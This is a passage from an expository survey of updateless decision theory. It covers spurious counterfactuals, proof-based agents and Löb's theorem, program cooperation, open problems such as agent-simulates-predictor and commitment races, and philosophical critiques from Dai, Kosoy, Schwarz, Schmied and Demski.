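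This is a serious difficulty for anyone who reads Slepnev's "logically implies" as "provably implies", because the agent does the wrong thing even though every step of the proof is valid. A theory of this kind also needs a rule for which proofs the agent should act on.

### Agents that know their search order

*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly when a simple agent fails in this way. The agent has a provability oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, it asks the oracle about the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves. That order is part of the agent's code, so proofs in PA can use it.

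In the earlier choice between $5 and $10, suppose the first payoff the agent tries to prove is 0 for taking the $10 and 5 for taking the $5. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, it would also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", because the premise would be provably false. The agent would then record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. So if PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent won't take it. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent won't take the $10. If the agent had first tried to prove that taking the $10 pays 10, it would have chosen correctly.

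Benson-Tilsen showed that such an agent's choice depends only on each action's true utility and the first utility the agent checks for that action. He then proved that only one search strategy guarantees the best available result whatever the true utilities are. In that strategy, the agent starts by checking the highest possible utility for each action, or a symbol that counts as higher than any number.

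This serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that the action gives the highest payoff, and the agent would have a reason to take it. The result covers only deterministic universes where the payoff depends only on the action and PA can prove the payoff of the chosen action. Within that class, no other search order works as a general solution.

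Benson-Tilsen was not happy with this conclusion. An agent that plays chicken seems to undermine its self-knowledge, and he wasn't sure it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent that is certain it won't take an action has to condition on an event of probability zero, which is undefined. Telling the agent to take any action it assigns probability zero might only raise that probability to an infinitesimal. He took this as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about mathematics.

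### The version in provability logic

By November 2014, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev had found a way to drop the chicken rule. He restated the oracle agent in provability logic, which adds the symbol □ to ordinary logic, where □X means that PA proves X. There are finitely many actions and outcomes, and the agent looks at every provable statement of the form "if I take a, the outcome is o" and takes the action paired with the best outcome. The 2011 agent looked for only one utility per action.

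Suppose PA proved that this agent won't take some action. PA would then also prove that the action leads to every outcome, including the best one. The agent would therefore take either that action, which is impossible if PA is sound, or another one that provably leads to the best outcome. Fallenstein put this more precisely in the comments, saying that the agent is guaranteed either to get the best possible outcome or to find no spurious counterfactuals.

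Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows how the translation works. A world pays 10 for one action and 5 for the other. Let A mean that the agent takes the better action and U mean that the utility is 10. The agent's code gives A ↔ □(A → U), since it takes that action exactly when PA proves that the action leads to 10. The world's code gives U ↔ A. Substituting A for U gives

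A ↔ □(A → A)

PA proves A → A, so A is true and the agent gets 10. Fallenstein believed that a program could solve every problem of this type by similar calculations.

But Fallenstein also found a problem where the agent chooses badly. Action 2 always gives a middling outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. If PA is sound, an agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, because PA can't have proved that the agent wouldn't take it.

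The agent takes action 2 and gets the middling outcome. Suppose PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. The agent would then take action 1 only if it had also found a proof that action 1 leads to something better. The two proofs would contradict each other, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, and by the rules of the problem action 1 would then lead to the worst outcome. So if PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, then action 1 does lead to the worst outcome. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, so the agent chooses action 2.

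Fallenstein worried that the agent gets no warning in this problem. PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, so every condition in the 2011 definition holds and action 2 counts as optimal, even though it looks plainly wrong. One could dismiss the problem as unfair, since the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. Any agent does badly on a problem designed to punish whatever it chooses, and an agent that used a stronger system than PA would escape this particular example.

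### Short proofs and backward reasoning

Readers of the 2011 post had suggested identifying spurious counterfactuals by the length of their proofs. If the shortest proof of "if P, then Q" goes through a proof that P is false, the statement is probably spurious. Slepnev answered that he could defeat such a test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. Scott Garrabrant later made a similar informal conjecture, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a counterexample that doesn't require altering the formal system.

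In this case action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it yields 10. Most people would say that action 1 would have yielded 10, but PA proves that it would have yielded 0.

The proof begins by supposing that the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0. Then PA must be consistent, and the agent's search must have succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA can verify that the search succeeded and that the agent therefore takes action 1, so it proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, so the supposition is false.

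The proof is valid, but it works backwards from the action to the successful search that caused it. In a causal model, finding an action's consequences involves first cutting the links from its causes. The post concluded that logic had no good equivalent of that cut. If the agent's search has a length limit, the wrong statement still has a short proof, while every proof that action 1 yields 10 is longer than the limit, so choosing the shorter proof would give the wrong answer.

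Philosophers call a conditional whose premise is logically impossible a "counterpossible". In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that decision theory needs an account of counterpossibles. Functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of UDT, needs one too, but Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that its proponents admit they have no satisfactory account.

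LessWrong's page on *spurious counterfactuals* lists a newer proposal, Christopher King's *Threatening to do the impossible* (February 2023). King thought giving programs an oracle was a bit of a cheat. Nesov replied that the chicken rule had dealt with the problem in 2011 and that the provability-logic version doesn't need that rule. He added that a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes the oracle unnecessary too. King accepted that others had found the idea before him.

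### Cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem also lets programs cooperate. Nesov credits Slepnev with an early algorithm that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma by finding proofs. Levine attributes a better-known version to Barász, Christiano, Fallenstein and three others. In it, a program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves that two FairBots both cooperate, each finds the proof and cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove it, so they cooperate. Andrew Critch proved a version for searches of limited length, provided the limit is large enough. Levine lists how large it has to be as an open problem.

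In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) made these results more exact by checking proofs about such programs, with limits on proof length, in the proof-checking language Lean. They also worked out the previously unknown outcome of a match between a program that defects unless it proves its opponent cooperates and one that cooperates unless it proves its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. The first never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the second cooperates.

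*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* tried to get cooperation by a simpler route than Löb's theorem. Its program cooperates if a proof of its own cooperation would imply that the opponent cooperates. A follow-up, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, appeared in July 2026. In the comments on the earlier post, its author was still considering different ways to define "this action has this consequence" and wanted to start from an algorithm before writing more formulas.

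## Unsolved problems and later doubts about the theory

In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a reader called ata asked which problems in decision theory remained open. Slepnev listed five: a predictor that the agent can outthink, a population in which CDT agents do best, a bargaining game that favours the weaker player, a bet on the consistency of arithmetic, and games between agents who know each other's source code. Dai returned to the list in 2023 and considered all of them definitely open except the bet, which he was unsure about.

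### Agent simulates predictor

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has far more computing power than Omega. It can run Omega's whole program and read off the forecast. Omega can't run the agent's program, but it can reason about it in general terms. The agent loses the million as follows:

1. Omega works out that the agent is powerful enough to simulate it and will do so.
2. The agent will then know the forecast and treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed, so it will take both boxes, as a CDT agent would.
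3. Omega can establish this before it has settled on a forecast. It forecasts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent runs the simulation, learns that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A weaker agent that predictably took one box would get $1,000,000. ata asked why the strong agent couldn't choose not to simulate Omega. Slepnev answered that he wanted a general theory that would get this case right automatically, and that the existing formal versions of UDT included no concept of "stop thinking". His proof-searching agent would find no proof that taking one box leads to a prediction of one box, because it doesn't know that its search will use only a small part of its computing power.

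Nesov didn't think the agent was making a mistake. He argued that the predictor is in effect a rock, since its forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and that the problem merely stipulates a rock marked "two boxes". Another agent might meet a rock marked "one box" and leave richer, but it would be facing a different problem, so its success wouldn't show that it chose better.

The commenter Gary Drescher accepted that the forecast doesn't depend on the decision in UDT's sense of "depend". He questioned whether an agent should use that sense to make decisions, and said that UDT's own answer wasn't enough reason to agree. Nesov replied that the arguments for UDT's sense of dependence might be strong enough to cover this case too. Slepnev sided with Drescher, because a human could win in this case but a UDT agent couldn't.

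Dai replied to Nesov in 2023 that Omega is not like a rock, because it reaches its forecast by reasoning about the agent. It forecasts two boxes because it knows that UDT1.1 will update on the result of the simulation. Dai seems to be right. If the agent ignored the result, the same reasoning would lead Omega to forecast one box, so the forecast depends on how the agent works. Nesov now prefers a version in which the agent can choose whether to simulate the predictor and whether to use the result.

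The outcome also depends on details that the informal story leaves out. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes formal versions in which one program has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. Proof-based UDT takes one box for the right reasons in one version and takes both boxes in another. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists further posts on the problem, including one on whether it is a fair test.

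Slepnev's bargaining game has a similar structure. Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total more than $10, neither gets anything, and otherwise each gets what she wrote. Two superintelligences could presumably settle on $5 each. But a human facing a superintelligence can demand $9, knowing that it will predict this and ask for the remaining $1. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a later statement of the game by Soares and Fallenstein, in which the stronger player follows UDT and can simulate the human completely. Nesov called the human a "$9 rock", and Dai answered, as before, that the human demands $9 because she has worked out that her opponent will adapt to whatever she does.

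### Logical updatelessness

In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent pays because seeing tails doesn't change its weights. In "agent simulates predictor", the agent learns a mathematical fact, the output of Omega's program, and UDT1.1 changes its choice in response. An obvious fix is logical updatelessness, which means not updating on mathematical facts either. Before running the simulation, the agent would compare the policies of taking one box and taking both, regardless of the simulation's result. If Omega can foresee which policy the agent will adopt, the first is worth $1,000,000 and the second $1,000. The agent could still run the simulation, but the result wouldn't change its choice.

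It is hard to say how much mathematics such an agent should start with. It needs enough to work out where its policies lead, including that the forecast will match its policy, but if it knows too much, it may already know the forecast. A fair coin has natural weights of 1/2 and 1/2, but no weights are equally natural for the possible outputs of a program that in fact has only one output.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this difficulty for logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. One of its two obstacles is that an agent using logical inductors isn't updateless about computations. The post presents this as a general problem that could arise in other frameworks too.

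Even an agent with suitable starting weights could do badly against others like itself. If committing early makes an opponent adapt, each player has a reason to commit before working out what the other will do. If both players reason this way in the $10 game, each demands $9 and gets nothing. LessWrong writers call this problem a commitment race.

After working on logical updatelessness with Abram Demski, Soto (2024) wrote in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that a fully satisfactory version looked unlikely to exist. In the comments, he granted that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that has a prior and only wants to maximize expected value under that prior. But he thought updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they could get stuck with a bad prior and would more often fail to coordinate.

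An agent could instead be updateless about observations and still act on any mathematics it learns. It would then have less reason to avoid thinking, but it would still lose the million when facing a weaker predictor.

### When CDT agents do better

The next problem on Slepnev's list is "2TDT-1CDT", named after a version with two followers of timeless decision theory (TDT) and one of CDT. The problem arises equally for UDT. Suppose that 90% of a population follows UDT and 10% follows CDT. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma once in random pairs, and no player can tell which theory her partner follows. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, she gets 5 and her partner gets 0.

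The UDT agents all reason alike, so each can treat her choice as settling what the others do. They cooperate because that gets them 2.7 each on average (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0), while they would get 1 each if they all defected. A CDT agent takes her partner's move as given and defects, which gets her 4.6 on average (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1).

The UDT agents have made no mistake, since 2.7 is better than 1. But a CDT agent in this population does not want to become a UDT agent, which weakens the argument for recommending UDT because its followers end up richer. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a version with one CDT agent and 99 followers of logical decision theory, Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes UDT.

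Nesov asked in 2010 why anyone considered the problem unresolved. Dai answered in 2023 with the example of a population of TDT agents in which a random mutation turns one into a CDT agent. The mutant does better than the rest and should avoid becoming like them or handing its decisions to a program that reasons as they do. Dai asked how people could know that they weren't in the mutant's position.

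One commenter replied that the size of the groups explains the result. If each group picks the strategy that maximizes its own average, the large group cooperates, because its members mostly meet each other, and the small group defects. Another commenter imagined a population of only UDT agents, with 99% in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. The red-room agents might defect too, since they know they are a small minority that can exploit the majority.

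Dai answered that reversing the mix doesn't reverse the result. With 10% UDT agents and 90% CDT agents, a UDT agent gets only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 by cooperating, so everyone defects and gets 1. The UDT minority gains nothing, so being in a minority can't be the whole explanation. The commenter with the coloured rooms conceded this difference, but argued that UDT agents who cared about outcompeting CDT agents could defect as well. By cooperating, they show that they would rather get 2.7 than hold their rivals to 1. This is a good defence of their choice, but it gives the CDT agent no reason to join them.

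### A bet on arithmetic and games between programs

In Slepnev's bet, action A pays $5 and action B pays $10, and either pays another $1 if anyone ever proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. B is clearly better, but no program is guaranteed to finish calculating the total, and an agent that looks for a proof of one exact payoff won't find it. Nesov's solution was to use ranges. The agent can prove that A pays $5 or $6 and that B pays $10 or $11, which is enough to choose B. Another reader then proposed a bet in which the ranges overlap. A pays $5, plus $6 if someone proves P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check. B pays $10, plus $5 if someone proves the opposite. Anyone confident that P ≠ NP will be proved should choose A, but an agent can't work this out from the ranges alone, which are $5 or $11 for A and $10 or $15 for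 B.

The last problem on the list covers games between agents who know each other's code and whose interests only partly conflict. Proof-based programs can cooperate in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious bargain. Slepnev's example was a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs. A player who gains little from mutual cooperation might insist on a deal that lets her defect some of the time, and knowing the other player's code doesn't determine which deal they should make. Nesov thought that solving this problem would first require a better understanding of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty.

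### Dai's doubts and Kosoy's reply

In September 2023 Dai published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, in which he wrote that he was "really not sure" whether UDT was even on the right track. He suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT, should have presented FDT as evidence of how puzzling decision theory is, and perhaps shouldn't have called it a clear advance. He then withdrew the criticism as probably unfair, since he hadn't objected when he saw drafts. He recalled that UDT had at first seemed to solve several problems at once, and that nobody knew the remaining ones would stay open for so long.

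LessWrong lists two later posts as mentioning *Another attempt to explain UDT*. One is Dai's, and the other compares decision theories, focusing on those that use logical counterfactuals.

Dai named seven problems. Four of them are 2TDT-1CDT, commitment races, the general difficulty of game theory under UDT, and how to define what would follow from a choice the agent doesn't make. Spurious counterfactuals had already made that last problem urgent. The other three problems are directly relevant to Slepnev's explanation.

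UDT's utility function ranks whole histories of universes, so it leaves out an agent's special concern for itself. Slepnev's "you're all your copies at once" also assumes no such concern, but people do seem to care about themselves in particular. Neal describes someone who expects a simulated participant in Newcomb's problem to stop existing soon after choosing. If she cares only about her own fate, she should decide as though she were the real participant, because if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to what happens to her. The causal argument for taking both boxes then applies again.

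UDT also turns disputes about probability in cases like Sleeping Beauty into differences in preference. Dai asked whether this was correct and where the preferences would come from. Finally, the theory assumes that an agent can read its own source code and so treat the correlation between its decisions and those of other agents as a mathematical question, but humans have no source code to read.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that these problems were less open than Dai suggested. She works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent considers sets of probability distributions and guards against the worst one in a set. She thought progress on that theory supported the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations, but that none of the old formal versions of UDT was right.

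For games, Kosoy proposed a process she calls haggling. Each agent starts by demanding its best possible payoff, then gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members demand. That group fixes its strategy, and the others keep lowering their demands. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, identical hagglers all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate. A CDT agent might therefore switch to some form of haggling and do no worse than before, which would remove Dai's puzzle.

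She also argued that no theory can do best in every game. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Any sensible theory swerves when the opponent is a rock that always goes straight. Two identical followers of the theory have to share the advantage, so the rock does better against the theory than the theory does against itself. Dai answered that a rock isn't a decision theory, so this wasn't the same puzzle.

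Dai remained sceptical because, in his experience, approaches that look close to solving a philosophical problem tend to run into a series of new problems. His caution was reasonable, since the haggling work was unpublished and Kosoy withdrew some of her claims about it during the discussion. Her theory also contains a "monotonicity principle" that is hard to reconcile with human values. One way to do so would be to accept that experiences worse than death don't matter, but she disliked this solution.

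*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested the approach on Newcomb's problem. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads the agent's policy and forecasts that it will take one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one box and is empty otherwise. Taking one box is best when α is above 0.55, and taking both is best below that. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the better option when it had full information about the rewards. The result supports Kosoy on problems with a single agent and a predictor, but the harder disputes with Dai were about games between agents.

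### Rational choice or commitment

Some philosophers reject the standard by which theories like UDT count as successful. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT paper for a journal and published his objections to it in *On Functional Decision Theory* in 2018. His main objection also applies to UDT.

In one of Schwarz's cases, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. FDT still recommends taking only the box with the million, though taking both would pay $1,000 more. In another, a blackmailer will ruin someone who doesn't pay $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls such advice insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

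He argues that the payoffs don't settle the matter, because the result depends on which agents are compared. Among agents who can see the million, those who follow CDT leave with more. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also includes how often each kind of agent sees the million. An engineer deciding what sort of agent to build would care about that frequency, but the best choice would still depend on the environment, since someone might set out to punish FDT agents. The engineer could also build a CDT agent that cares about others, or one too proud to give in to blackmail.

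A reader objected that the cases where CDT does better are impossible if the predictor never errs. Schwarz replied that he had meant very reliable but fallible predictors, so such cases can occur. He admitted he couldn't prove his standard from neutral premises. UDT's supporters have the same difficulty with anyone who thinks only the actual outcome matters in counterfactual mugging.

Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, offers a way for the two sides to agree on what to do. Both accept that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. Schmied proposes committing generally to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally. In practice, the resulting advice would match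 FDT's.

Schmied tests this on a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. An agent must take one of two boxes. It sees a bomb in the left box, while the right box would only cover the room in glitter that takes a few hours to clean up. Omega put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box on seeing the bomb, and such predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Judged in advance, committing to the left box avoids the cleaning at a tiny risk of death. But an agent that has made this commitment and sees the bomb must take the left box and burn. The commitment view makes this easier to understand, but it is still hard to believe that anyone should do it.

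Dai objected in the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that this gives up the word "rational" too early. He wanted to first rule out a more elegant account on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied doesn't consider the commitment view the final answer either. His series *Decision theory and metaphysics* argues that the full theory needs metaphysical assumptions and that these are true.

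Demski resists the division for a different reason in *Coherent Care* (2026). He treats a decision problem as a procedure that may consult an agent in several situations, some of them imagined by a predictor, before it produces a result, so what the agent would do in one situation can't be judged apart from the others. He also thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose. Good advice therefore shouldn't set those decisions against one another, as the commitment view does when it has an earlier self force a later one to act irrationally.

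Demski argues that UDT gives the best procedure for each problem in a broad class where what the agent expects to see matches what actually happens. But it doesn't give one procedure that is best for all of them, because someone has to supply the prior, whereas CDT and EDT can work from the agent's current beliefs. Demski considers the need for a supplied prior a real disadvantage of UDT. It also raises questions, including which mathematical truths the prior should contain.

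LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, says more bluntly that in some senses UDT "does not learn". Dai's urn example worked because the agent's prior covered every possible order of drawing. An agent whose prior gave almost no weight to the world it lives in would keep making sacrifices for universes it has good reason to think aren't its own. Open-minded updatelessness would let such an agent change some of its weights without fully updating on everything it sees. Demski and others have worked on the idea since 2023, and his latest post on LessWrong's list, *Geometric UDT*, is from November 2025.
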